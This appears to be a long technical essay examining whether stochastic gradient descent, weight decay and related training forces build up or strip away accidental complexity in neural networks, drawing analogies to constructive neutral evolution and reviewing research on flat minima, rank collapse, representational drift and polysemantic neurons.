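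In *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, Ginsburg (2020) proves that SGD noise shrinks the imbalance in networks that multiply any number of weights together, if the learning rate adapts suitably. In Ginsburg's continuous version of training, the imbalance stays constant even with noise, so the effect depends on taking discrete steps.

### The general theory

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a similar result for networks of any shape trained on noisy labels with squared error. The squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples, acts as a penalty, although no one added it to the loss. Training settles at a zero-error solution only if no neighboring zero-error solution has a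 lower penalty. In the two-weight network, the output is ab and its gradient is (b, a), so the penalty is again a² + b².

The solutions are like the floor of a valley. Label noise moves the weights across the valley and the gradient pulls them back, so they jitter around the floor. At a distance d from the floor, the loss is about ½hd², where h is the valley's curvature at that place. The loss would fall if the weights returned to the floor or moved along the valley to where h is smaller, so the gradient has a component in each direction. The component along the valley is the source of the push, and it is proportional to d². The average of d² is proportional to the learning rate η, and each step multiplies the gradient by η again, so the weights move along the valley at a speed proportional to η².

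Li and colleagues turned this picture into an exact equation for the limit of small learning rates. If the label errors have variance σ², the average movement along the valley in one step is

−(η²σ²/4) × gradient of the total curvature

where the total curvature is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, which mathematicians call the trace of the Hessian. For the two-weight network, this formula gives the same rate of shrinkage as the direct calculation. The movement is slow. Reaching the valley floor takes a number of steps on the order of 1/η, while moving a substantial distance along it takes on the order of 1/η². With η = 0.001, that is thousands of steps compared with millions.

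In this limit, the equation for label noise contains no randomness, so two runs that start from the same solution with different random errors follow the same path. The motion is closer to selection than to chance drift, even though noise drives it, because weights that jitter in a wide valley have a lower average loss than weights that jitter in a narrow one. This result depends on the shape of the noise. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, Li and colleagues derive a random walk over the solutions, combined with a push toward flatter ones.

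The push can change behavior on inputs outside the training data. Blanc and colleagues trained small networks to fit twelve points on a graph. Without label noise, five networks with different random starting weights all fitted the points exactly, but their curves differed visibly between the points. With label noise, ten networks with different random starting weights all produced simple curves, close to straight segments from point to point. The noise removed the accidental differences that came from the starting weights. If such noise is common in training, this result counts against the idea that accidents accumulate.

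### When the noise dies out

If the labels are clean and the network can fit every example exactly, r shrinks to zero and the noise disappears with it. In the two-weight network, a run with clean labels and η = 0.1 that starts at a = 2, b = 0 loses only about 1.5% of its imbalance before the weights stop moving.

Blanc and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a 100 × 100 table of numbers, which had a simple underlying pattern, from 2,500 measurements. The model fitted the measurements quickly with or without label noise, but without the noise its error on new measurements stayed large. When they added noise, that error fell to zero, though much later than the training error did. Leftovers from the starting weights are therefore most likely to survive when the data are clean and easy to fit.

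Weights may keep moving even without added label noise. Blanc and colleagues point out that random label errors of ±δ have the same effect as including each example twice, once with its label raised by δ and once with it lowered by δ. They suggest that any data no model can fit exactly might have a similar effect, but leave this to future work.

### Language models don't reach zero loss

Text contains this kind of conflict. The words "She opened the" are followed by "door" in one document and "letter" in another, so even a model that predicts the true probabilities has a positive loss. Each sample still pushes the weights in some direction, and the noise in the updates never disappears.

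Liu, Xie and colleagues prove in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) that when a language model predicts the true probabilities, the strength of the gradient noise in each direction equals the curvature of the loss in that direction. The label-noise theory requires this condition, so ordinary SGD on text should move toward flatter solutions without artificial noise.

Liu and colleagues tested this with models that fill in a hidden word, using artificial text for which they could calculate the true probabilities. In two experiments, the total curvature kept falling after the loss had leveled off. Over the same period, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity became more accurate, by 1.6 percentage points in one experiment and 4.0 in the other. They also trained a model with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. Its pretraining loss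 was 3.20, the same as a normal model's, but its total curvature was higher (19.3 compared with 8.0) and the classifier was less accurate (50.2% compared with 55.7%).

Liu and colleagues also tested a classifier that read the exact true probabilities, as if from a lookup table with a perfect pretraining loss. On one task it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a classifier on a normally trained model. So the pretraining loss alone doesn't determine what a later stage of training can build on, even if the loss of the trained models was still improving by an amount too small to notice. The link to the theory is weaker, because the theorem is about SGD and these models were trained with AdamW, a different algorithm. Liu and colleagues also say that reaching the minimum possible loss on real large-scale text would have taken too much compute to attempt.

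Real language models therefore mostly have directions that are nearly flat. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* describes training as following a river that slopes gently downhill along the bottom of a steep valley.

 

That 2026 paper also reports that Wen and colleagues proved, for a simple artificial language, that predictable tokens correspond to the flat directions and uncertain tokens to the steep ones. A choice between two tokens shows why. If the model gives one token probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. Movement down the river still lowers the loss, so it is a slow form of ordinary selection.

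Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this late stage in models with 93 million and 170 million weights. Their theory uses a noise scale τ, proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, which is the amount of data in each step's sample. If training ran long enough to reach equilibrium, the probability of finding the weights in a particular valley would be proportional to

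e^(−L/τ) / √(product of the valley's curvatures)

where L is the loss at the bottom. This resembles Kimura's threshold for mutations, with a large batch in the role of a large population. If two valleys have the same shape and their losses differ by a tenth of τ, the better one is only about 10% more probable. If they differ by ten times τ, it is about 22,000 times more probable. Noise can therefore hide a small difference in loss, just as drift can hide a small difference in fitness.

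In the experiments, larger batches led to deeper, narrower valleys. The largest batches also gave the model about 16 times as much text over the same number of steps, which could explain part of the difference in depth. In a more convincing test, Zhou and colleagues changed the settings partway through training. They divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or divided the learning rate by four and multiplied the batch size by four. All three changes reduce τ equally, and they produced nearly identical loss curves. The equilibrium formula is less certain, because Li and colleagues expect the number of steps needed to jump between valleys to grow exponentially with 1/η.

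### What the Adam optimizer changes

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which also steadily shrinks the weights. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients still move substantially. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that with label noise, Adam also moves toward flatter solutions, but it lowers the sum of the square roots of the curvatures for individual weights, while SGD lowers the sum of the curvatures themselves. In the two-weight network, Adam therefore lowers |a| + |b| and SGD lowers a² + b², both of which are lowest at a = b = 1.

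In other problems the two algorithms reach different solutions. When only 50 of 10,000 input features mattered, Adam found the right ones from about 420 examples, while SGD's error fell more gradually as the number of examples grew. In a task that required finding a simple pattern in a matrix, Adam's solutions did worse than SGD's on new data. The proof assumes the weights are already close to a solution and that Adam averages gradient sizes over a very long period. It also leaves out the step in AdamW that shrinks the weights, so it doesn't fully cover how developers train large models.

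Adam also lets flat directions influence what a network learns. Singh made pairs of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and rotated the query and key matrices of one twin so that both computed the same function. The twins then learned addition modulo 47 from the same data in the same order. With SGD, they continued to compute the same function, apart from rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step about 10,000 times as much as twins that differed only by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%.

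The twins had identical losses at the start, yet an arbitrary choice of coordinates affected which solution Adam found. This accident clearly influenced what the networks computed, though the twins may still have behaved similarly. In a related experiment, Singh fine-tuned twins on text by training a small set of added weights, and their losses on new text ended within 0.001 of each other.

### Mutation and SGD noise

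Gradient descent can be mathematically equivalent to a simple kind of evolution. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) consider a single network that changes by mutation. At each step, every weight changes by a small random amount with standard deviation s. If the loss doesn't rise, the network keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔL, the network keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where a larger β means stricter selection.

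Harmful changes are less likely to survive, so the surviving changes move the weights toward lower loss on average. Whitelam and colleagues prove that when the mutations are very small, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βs²/2, plus random noise of equal strength in every direction. This holds for any network architecture and doesn't require a population. In a flat direction, selection has no effect and the weights wander freely, which closely parallels genetic drift. With s = 0.001, a freely wandering weight typically moves about 0.1 in 10,000 steps.

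SGD noise differs from mutation because it comes from the training examples. If a change in the weights leaves the output for every example the same, no example's gradient has a component in that direction, so neither does the noise. The noise therefore acts mostly across the valley of low loss and moves the weights along it only indirectly, whereas mutation constantly produces neutral changes. SGD noise also weakens as the errors shrink and stops if the network fits every example exactly, while mutation continues however well adapted an organism is.

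These differences make it much harder for a network's weights to drift freely than for a genome to. Some of the drift that does occur is one-way, because noise can permanently switch off neurons or make weight matrices simpler. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, which is chance in which rollouts earn a reward, and this can shift a model's behavior even when the rewards are random.

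### Codes that change while performance stays the same

Weights can still move randomly where neither the loss nor the curvature favors any direction. The activity of a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, forms an internal code for each input. In a network without nonlinear steps, rotating this code and reversing the rotation in the next layer changes neither the outputs nor the total curvature, so nothing pushes the code toward a particular orientation. The jitter across the valley can then cause lasting movement along it. Because the valley floor bends, a step straight across it at one point has a slight component along it at another, and these small displacements can add up.

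Neuroscientists have observed something similar in animals, which they call representational drift. An animal's neurons can change how they respond to a stimulus while its behavior stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines it as a change in the internal code for a task that doesn't tend to reverse and doesn't affect performance.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, used theory and simulations to study drift in a linear network that keeps learning from new samples. They found that SGD noise makes the weights fluctuate within a limited range across the valley of low loss but spread out at random along it. This spread gradually changes how the hidden layer represents each stimulus. The change is slower for stimuli the network sees often, which matches experiments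 on the part of the brain that processes smells.

The drift also depends on what the network learns from and how. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) reports that some effects of the data on drift appear across several kinds of network and learning rule, and that drift from other sources of noise should look different. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) compares methods for learning new tasks without losing old ones. It links the amount and organization of drift to whether a method limits changes in individual weights or only in the outputs or certain patterns of activity.

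A network's hidden code can change a lot without changing the function the network computes. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), researchers trained a simple decoder to read a linear network's hidden code, then moved the network's weights in a random walk among equally good solutions. The decoder soon performed much worse, although the network still computed the same function. Because the researchers imposed this walk, the experiment shows how much room there is for drift, but not how far training would move the weights. It does mean that a tool for reading a model's internal activity could stop working after further training, even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

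Drift that rotates the code in a linear network replaces it with an equivalent one that is no more complex, and later noise can rotate it again. Such drift could contribute to a ratchet only if a later change worked with the new code but not with the old one, so that going back would raise the loss.

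## Does training build up unneeded complexity or strip it away?

In constructive neutral evolution, chance builds lasting dependencies when five conditions occur together: excess capacity, masking of damage, random change, a bias toward complicating changes, and purifying selection. Neural networks have at least weak forms of four of these. The bias toward complicating changes is doubtful, because most of the evidence suggests that networks are biased toward simplicity.

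Developers normally fix the number of weights before training starts, so a network can't gain parts the way a genome can. It can become more complex only by using more of its parts or by making them more dependent on one another.

### Four ingredients that networks have

Excess capacity is easy to find, since large networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training examples.

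Researchers look for masking by ablation, which means switching off one part of a network or replacing its output with its output on a different input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so directly favors backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Across models of several families and sizes, later parts of the model masked some of the damage. The repair was seldom complete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcompensated.

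Random change comes from SGD noise, although this noise moves weights along flat directions much less freely than mutation changes a genome.

Gradient descent also corrects damage better than purifying selection does. Selection removes organisms that carry a harmful mutation, but it doesn't produce the mutation that would repair the harm. A gradient gives the direction of repair for every weight at once. A dependency lasts in cells because very few mutations would undo it, but gradient descent can undo one in a network even if almost no random change would, as long as each small step toward the repair lowers the loss.

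### Idle weights and simple functions

Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Training on the loss counteracts this shrinkage only for useful weights. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, the AdamW algorithm multiplies an idle weight by 0.99997 at every step, so after 100,000 steps only about 5% of it remains. Weight decay moves an unused part toward zero, where it has no effect, whereas mutation turns unused genes into random broken versions that can interfere with other parts of the organism.

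Simple functions also tend to correspond to more settings of a network's weights. If a network doesn't use one of its neurons, that neuron's incoming weights can take any values without changing the output, so functions that need fewer neurons leave more weights free to vary. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues repeatedly gave a small network random weights and found that simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. If training moved randomly among equally good solutions, it would probably end at a simple function.

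The machinery could still be complex, because most of those settings are full of idle weights with arbitrary values. The counting also depends on the size being fixed. In Walsh's computer game, where teams could grow, the counting favored extra parts.

### One-way jumps to lower rank

The clearest one-way change that anyone has proved for SGD is toward lower rank, which is the number of independent patterns that a matrix combines. A table of film ratings has rank 1 if every viewer's ratings are a multiple of the same list, and rank 2 if they mix the same two lists.

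*Implicit bias of SGD in L_2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear steps in between. The networks are trained to fill in the missing entries of a partly observed matrix. The loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which has the same effect as weight decay. Wang and Jacot prove that SGD always has some chance of jumping from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one, and no chance of jumping back.

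The shape of the penalty explains why there is no way back. If the network has L weight matrices and the patterns in its output have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, the smallest possible penalty is

λL × (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

With three matrices, the penalty on a pattern of strength s is 3λs^(2/3), while a weak new pattern can improve the fit only roughly in proportion to s. When s is 0.001, s^(2/3) is ten times as large as s, and when s is a millionth, it is a hundred times as large. If a new pattern is weak enough, the penalty therefore outweighs the improvement in fit. Training takes small steps, so a new pattern has to start out weak, and the penalty keeps pushing it back to zero.

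A run of unusual samples can move the network to a simpler solution. Suppose each step uses one known entry of the matrix, and for T steps in a row every entry comes from the same r columns. The weights that serve only the other columns just decay during those steps, and the network loses the patterns they carried. For a matrix with d columns and at least as many rows, this has probability (r/d)^T, and T must be at least on the order of 1/(λη). With two columns, r = 1 and T = 50, the probability is about 1 in 10¹⁵. Other sequences of samples can also cause a jump, but Wang and Jacot concede that the average wait "can easily be absurdly large".

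Wang and Jacot observed jumps to lower rank on a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry. The top row was 1 and the unknown, and the bottom row was 0.25 and 1. Filling the gap with 4 makes one row a multiple of the other, which gives rank 1. Ordinary gradient descent tends to fill such gaps with a small number, which gives rank 2. SGD with a high learning rate and a strong penalty dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot split off copies of the network at various times and trained them with gentler settings. Only the copies made after the jump got the missing entry right. When they replaced 0.25 with 0.1, all five networks with four matrices jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five with three matrices did.

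This ratchet can also destroy useful structure. If training continued forever, the theorem implies that the rank would fall to 1 or less even if the task needed more. The proof requires more than one hidden layer, a small penalty and a small learning rate. It also assumes that SGD can draw the same entry many times in a row. But developers usually shuffle the data and use each example once per pass, which may prevent a long enough run of similar samples.

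### Noise that removes and merges neurons

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found a related effect in nonlinear networks. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, then with most common activation functions the neuron's output and the gradients of its weights are zero for every input, so SGD can never change these weights. Similarly, two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights stay identical because they receive identical gradients.

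Noise can pull a network into these traps. Near zero, the noise in a weight is roughly proportional to the weight itself, so it acts like repeated multiplication. Multiply a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, over and over. The average over many such numbers never changes, but one increase and one decrease together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original, so a typical number shrinks toward zero. For a single weight w, Chen and colleagues show that the noise wins if

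L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at w = 0 and D(w) is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. L″(0) is negative if the loss would fall as the weight moved away from zero. Strong enough noise can therefore hold a neuron at zero even though the network would do better with it.

Chen and colleagues looked for this collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, several layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, though changes in batch size had no such simple effect. In VGG-16, the proportion of independent neurons dropped sharply where the layers double in width from 256 to 512 channels, so much of the extra capacity went unused. Chen and colleagues also kept the learning rate high for different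 lengths of time after accuracy leveled off, then lowered it. The longer they waited, the fewer independent neurons remained and the more accurate the final network was on new images.

In biology, duplicate parts lead to more complexity rather than less. The extra protein in the fungal ring became essential because two copies of a gene mutated differently. Walsh describes a proposed law under which complexity rises even without selection, because parts are more likely to become different than more alike. In Chen and colleagues' networks, the noise made parts more alike, and exact copies can't diverge unless something such as dropout affects them differently. But the collapse isn't always permanent, because the noise weakens when the learning rate falls, and a neuron that is close to zero but not exactly zero can then slowly grow back.

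### Forces that erase the starting point

An upward ratchet also needs accidents to last long enough for other parts to adapt to them. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, identify a force that removes some of them. Because SGD takes steps of finite size on random samples, it behaves approximately as if the loss had an extra term:

(η/4) × average squared length of the sample gradient

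In the two-weight network with output ab, this term is proportional to a² + b², so it creates the same push toward a = b as before. Ziyin and colleagues call such pushes entropic forces, by analogy with physics, and show that they break nearly all continuous symmetries. A symmetry here is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same, such as doubling one weight while halving another.

Without weight decay and in the limit of small learning rates, two deep linear networks that minimize this modified loss provably have hidden layers that match perfectly, apart from rotation and overall scale. This holds even if the networks have different sizes and see differently transformed versions of the same data. Such networks keep almost no trace of their starting weights. But the forces don't break discrete symmetries, so which neuron does which job can still depend on chance.

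This is evidence against lasting accidents but not for simplicity, because, as Ziyin and colleagues point out, all the solutions in their proof compute the same function and are equally simple. They also conclude that SGD is not inherently biased toward flat minima. If some outputs are much noisier than others, the same force can lead to sharper solutions, which limits how far the results on label noise generalize.

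### Complexity that grows because it helps

Networks that start with very small weights do become more complex during training. In a linear network with two weight matrices, the learned strength w of a pattern whose true strength is s grows at the rate

2w(s − w)

If two patterns have true strengths 4 and 1 and both start at w = 0.001, the network has learned half of the stronger one at time 1.04, when it has learned less than 1% of the weaker one. It reaches half of the weaker one at time 3.45. The rank rises one pattern at a time, with a plateau in the loss before each drop. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that researchers have proved this stepwise learning for linear networks and some two-layer networks, but not for the whole training of deeper ones.

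Each new pattern lowers the loss, so training selects for it in the ordinary way. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the noise in SGD added no patterns that the task didn't need. SGD usually learned more slowly than exact gradient descent, but it learned the same patterns in the same order. Without label noise, the randomness along each pattern peaked shortly before the network had fully learned it and then died away. The paper's equations assume that the layers stay balanced and that the patterns don't interfere with one another, but the order held in experiments where neither assumption was exactly true.

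### The case for an upward ratchet

Frank (2023) makes the best argument for the opposite view in *Robustness and complexity*. When a system gains a new protection against failure, its older parts matter less, so they decay. The system then can't lose the protection without exposing the decayed parts, and another layer of protection may later form on top. Frank's clearest example is data storage. Once engineers could spread copies of data over many disks, they switched to cheaper disks that failed more often, and the system came to depend on the copies. Frank admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find, and notes that the disks got worse because engineers were saving money, not through neutral drift.

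Frank suggests that evolution could produce layered, densely wired control systems similar to deep neural networks, and that such wiring may help organisms adapt. But engineers give a neural network its layers before training, so Frank's argument doesn't show that gradient descent adds any.

The decay itself could happen in a network. Suppose the correct output is 1, part A supplies an amount a, and a backup supplies a fraction c of whatever is missing. The output is a + c(1 − a), and half the squared error is

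L = ½(1 − a)²(1 − c)²

The loss pushes a upward with strength (1 − c)²(1 − a), and in this example weight decay pulls it down with strength 0.01a. Without a backup (c = 0), the two balance at a = 0.99. With a backup that supplies 90% of what is missing (c = 0.9), they balance at a = 0.5. The output is still 0.95, but it would fall to 0.5 if someone removed the backup. The backup has allowed part A to decay, as Frank's argument predicts.

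This arrangement doesn't last if training also adjusts c and applies the same weight decay to it. At a = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the loss pushes c up more strongly than decay pulls it down. As c rises, A matters even less, and the network ends with c near 0.99 and a near 0.01. One part, now the backup, again does nearly all of the job. The dependency could last if the backup also had another job that held c at 0.9. An upward ratchet in a real network would probably need parts that do more than one job.

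Self-repair in language models has simpler explanations than such a ratchet. Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms. The final normalization step rescales the model's internal activity to a standard size, so removing one contribution can magnify the rest. In addition, small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution cancel less of it when the head is missing. Rushing and Nanda regard the deeper reason for self-repair as unsettled. One hypothesis they discuss, iterative inference, is that each layer refines a running guess, so later layers would correct a bad guess whatever its cause. In all these cases, the repair could be a by-product of useful machinery. It could still mask damage, since in constructive neutral evolution the help exists before anything depends on it. But self-repair alone is not evidence that the ratchet has operated.

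### When networks can gain parts

Evolutionary algorithms can change a network's size as well as its weights. Whitelam and colleagues showed that evolving only the weights by small mutations amounts to noisy gradient descent. The ability to add parts is therefore the clearest difference between these algorithms and ordinary training.

In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) used an algorithm called NEAT to evolve networks that controlled robots in simulated duels. The robots collected food, and when they collided, the one with more energy won. The networks started with no hidden neurons, and mutations could add neurons and connections but never remove them. Over 500 generations, the average number of connections in the best networks tripled, and the average number of hidden neurons rose from zero to almost six.

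When mutations can only add to networks, the networks might grow whether or not growth helps. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore ran five control experiments in which they chose the winner of each duel at random. The smallest networks in these populations stayed much smaller than the successful ones in the real duels, so growth wasn't inevitable. They conclude that the successful networks grew because growth helped. Their scores also support this, since networks that could grow averaged 91.4%, compared with 80.3% for the best fixed design they tried.

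In the control, the largest networks in the random populations were bigger than the successful ones, so a lot of structure accumulated with no benefit. Programmers who use evolutionary algorithms call this bloat. NEAT limits it by letting networks compete mainly with others of similar structure, so that large networks don't replace small ones that do equally well.

In a more extreme case, described in an informal 2026 report, agents that evolved in changing environments had about 467 internal nodes, while agents from fixed environments had about 52, though both appeared to use the same strategy. The report gives the difference in complexity as 38-fold, but the node counts differ only by a factor of nine, and the comparison used a single seed. Bloat is the most likely explanation, but it doesn't obviously explain why control runs with the same software stayed small in unchanging environments.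 The larger networks may also have been doing something useful that the behavioral measures missed.

*Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) provides better evidence that networks can perform equally well but work differently inside. The evolved networks in the study all played a block-catching game perfectly but differed significantly in computational complexity.

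Networks trained by gradient descent can grow too, if someone designs them to. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes a network that starts with only inputs and outputs and adds parts that don't change its responses at first. The design places these parts where they are likely to help later, such as where different examples pull a weight in opposite directions and cancel out.

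### How far these results reach

The proofs for linear networks show what SGD can do, but rank is a narrow measure of complexity, and a linear network can't have a disposition as elaborate as a chatbot's. Chen and colleagues' classifiers are closer to practice, but they were trained on the same images repeatedly, whereas language models are trained on much of their pretraining text only once. Corlouer and colleagues discuss experiments by Nikhil Vyas and colleagues in which every sample was new. Networks that switched from high noise to low noise reached the same solution as networks that had low noise throughout, and the same was true of transformers. Noise may therefore simplify a language model much less than it simplifies an image classifier, which would make weight decay the more dependable pressure toward simplicity.

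These pressures also act on a model's parts rather than directly on its behavior. If a disposition needs its own machinery and that machinery doesn't lower the loss, weight decay will tend to remove it. If the disposition uses machinery the model needs anyway, as the chatbot's short paragraphs in Portuguese do, weight decay has nothing separate to remove. The bias toward simplicity is therefore a good reason to doubt that training accumulates elaborate useless machinery, but a much weaker one to doubt that models have unselected dispositions.

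### How to detect an upward ratchet

Ablating parts of a finished model can show which ones are essential, but not how they became so. To learn that, researchers would need to keep training a model on fresh data after its loss had nearly leveled off, saving copies along the way. They could then remove attention heads and neurons from each copy, one at a time and in pairs, to count how many it needs. If complexity ratchets upward, more parts should become essential, or more pairs of parts should become interdependent, while the loss stays the same.

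A rising count wouldn't be enough, because random wandering could also produce it. The next step would resemble the experiments on the fungal ring, with the advantage that researchers would have the actual ancestors as saved copies of the model. Suppose part A worked without part B in an early copy but needs B in a late one. Researchers could correct for any rotation of the internal code, put the late version of A into the early model, and then remove B. If removing B makes performance collapse with the late A but not with the early A, then A has come to depend on B.

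They would then have to test whether the dependency is hard to undo. They could remove B from the late model, resume training, and see whether A becomes independent again or the network rebuilds B. Repeating this with many pairs and seeds would show whether dependencies form more often than they disappear. To rule out a small benefit that selection could have favored, they could also train matching models with a penalty that prevents A from relying on B. If those models reached the same loss, the dependency wasn't needed. Running these experiments with and without weight decay would show whether decay prevents the ratchet or helps drive it by weakening protected parts.

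## Which features inside trained networks are accidents?

If complexity ratchets upward during training, it has to start from accidents. Researchers have found several possible accidents inside trained networks, including neurons that respond to unrelated things and tokens that a model never learned to process. A trait like these would support the idea that accidents can lead to elaborate dispositions only if it were both unselected and complex.

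### Sharing that lowers the loss

In the study of networks' inner workings, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is that training selects for them, even though they look like accidents.

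Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer hidden values and then reconstruct the list. The simplest case has two features and one hidden value. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability p, independently of the other. The network has two main options:

- It can store only the first feature and always guess p for the second. The average squared error is p(1 − p).
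- It can store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. The last step of the network replaces negative numbers with zero, so each output can respond to one sign only. This works perfectly unless both features are on. Then they cancel, both outputs are 0 instead of 1, and the squared error is 2. The average is 2p².

Sharing gives the lower error if p, the probability that each feature is on, is below 1/3. If p is 1%, the error from sharing is about 50 times smaller (0.0002 compared with 0.0099).

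Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern with five features and two hidden values. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. They call storing more features than hidden values superposition. Training selects for it because a network that shares its hidden values among features has a lower loss than one that doesn't. They suspect that large networks do the same, but say it is very unclear how far results from such small models generalize.

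### Sharing by chance

Superposition explains why features share neurons when a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that neurons can also become polysemantic, representing several features, when there are enough to go around.

The team's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how. At the start of training, small random weights connect each feature to every hidden neuron. The loss includes a penalty on the total activity of the hidden neurons, which favors representing each feature with few of them. Let S be the sum of the squares of one feature's weights, which approaches 1 as the network learns to reconstruct that feature. Leaving out a constant, the benefit of representing the feature pushes a weight of size w up with strength (1 − S)w, while the penalty pulls every weight down with the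 same strength λ. A weight therefore grows only if

w > λ/(1 − S)

With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when S is 0.9 and 0.5 when S is 0.98. As the threshold rises, more weights fall below it and shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature. That neuron is most likely to be the one that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

Two features can settle on the same neuron in this way. If 100 features each settle at random on one of 1,000 neurons, there are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. On average, about five pairs do, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused.

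About half of these collisions don't last. If both features have weights of the same sign, each one triggers the other's output, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the network can tell the features apart, as it can in superposition, so both stay on the neuron. For n features and m neurons, the expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/4m, or 2.5 in this example. The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden neurons, and the results fitted the formula fairly well. It predicts 64 shared neurons in the smallest network and four in the largest, which has 16 neurons for every feature.

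Training didn't select for the sharing in these networks, because a network with a shared neuron has the same loss and penalty as one without. The penalty selected for putting each feature on one neuron, but the starting weights determined whether another feature would end up there too. The sharing isn't complex, however, because it consists only of two features being on the same neuron.

The result also depends on the assumption that no training example contains two features at once. If dogs and airplanes appeared together, their opposite signals would cancel, and the loss would favor separating them. In discussion of the report, one reader predicted that the sharing would probably disappear if features occurred together often enough. The team agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features seldom occur together in practice. Developers also rarely use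 this kind of activity penalty, though Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

### Telling the two causes apart

Two features may share a neuron by chance or because the network has too few neurons to give each its own. The neuron can look the same in both cases, with a positive weight for one feature and a negative weight for the other. The cases differ in whether the network could have done equally well by separating the features, which we can't tell from the neuron alone.

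Adding neurons should affect the two kinds of sharing differently. With 1,000 features, superposition is no longer necessary once there are 1,000 neurons. Sharing by chance becomes rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, or a million in this case. This test would be hard to interpret in a real language model, because no one has a complete list of its features and a larger model may learn new ones.

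Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss another possible cause in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions in a network's internal code. Rotating the code mixes both features into the same neurons but leaves their directions perpendicular. Features can therefore share neurons even when there are enough neurons for all of them and they did not collide at the start of training. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Lecomte and colleagues have shown that accidental sharing can happen, but not that it is common.

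Even the amount of polysemanticity is uncertain. Researchers often judge what a neuron responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and others that found coherent-looking patterns for random directions in a network's activations about as often as for trained neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a different problem, in which some neurons seem to respond to two concepts because one word has two meanings. A neuron that responds to both riverbanks and savings banks may just be detecting the word "bank".

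### Information that the task doesn't need

Networks also carry information that is useless for their task. In 2020, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen made artificial images in which features such as shape, texture and color varied independently. They trained networks to classify the images by one feature, then checked whether a simple classifier could read the others from the networks' hidden activity. Training strengthened the relevant feature but only partly suppressed the irrelevant ones.

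The irrelevant information was there before training began. A network with random weights scrambles an image but doesn't erase its colors, so a simple classifier can often recover them. If training puts little pressure on the network to remove this information, some of it stays. Hermann and Lampinen found that trained networks resembled an untrained network more than they resembled networks trained on a different task.

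The starting network also influenced which features the trained network represented. When two features predicted the correct answer equally well, the trained network mostly represented the one that had been easier to read before training. This preference was unselected in the sense that the loss didn't favor either feature. But it wasn't pure chance, because the network's design makes some features easier to read whatever the random starting weights are.

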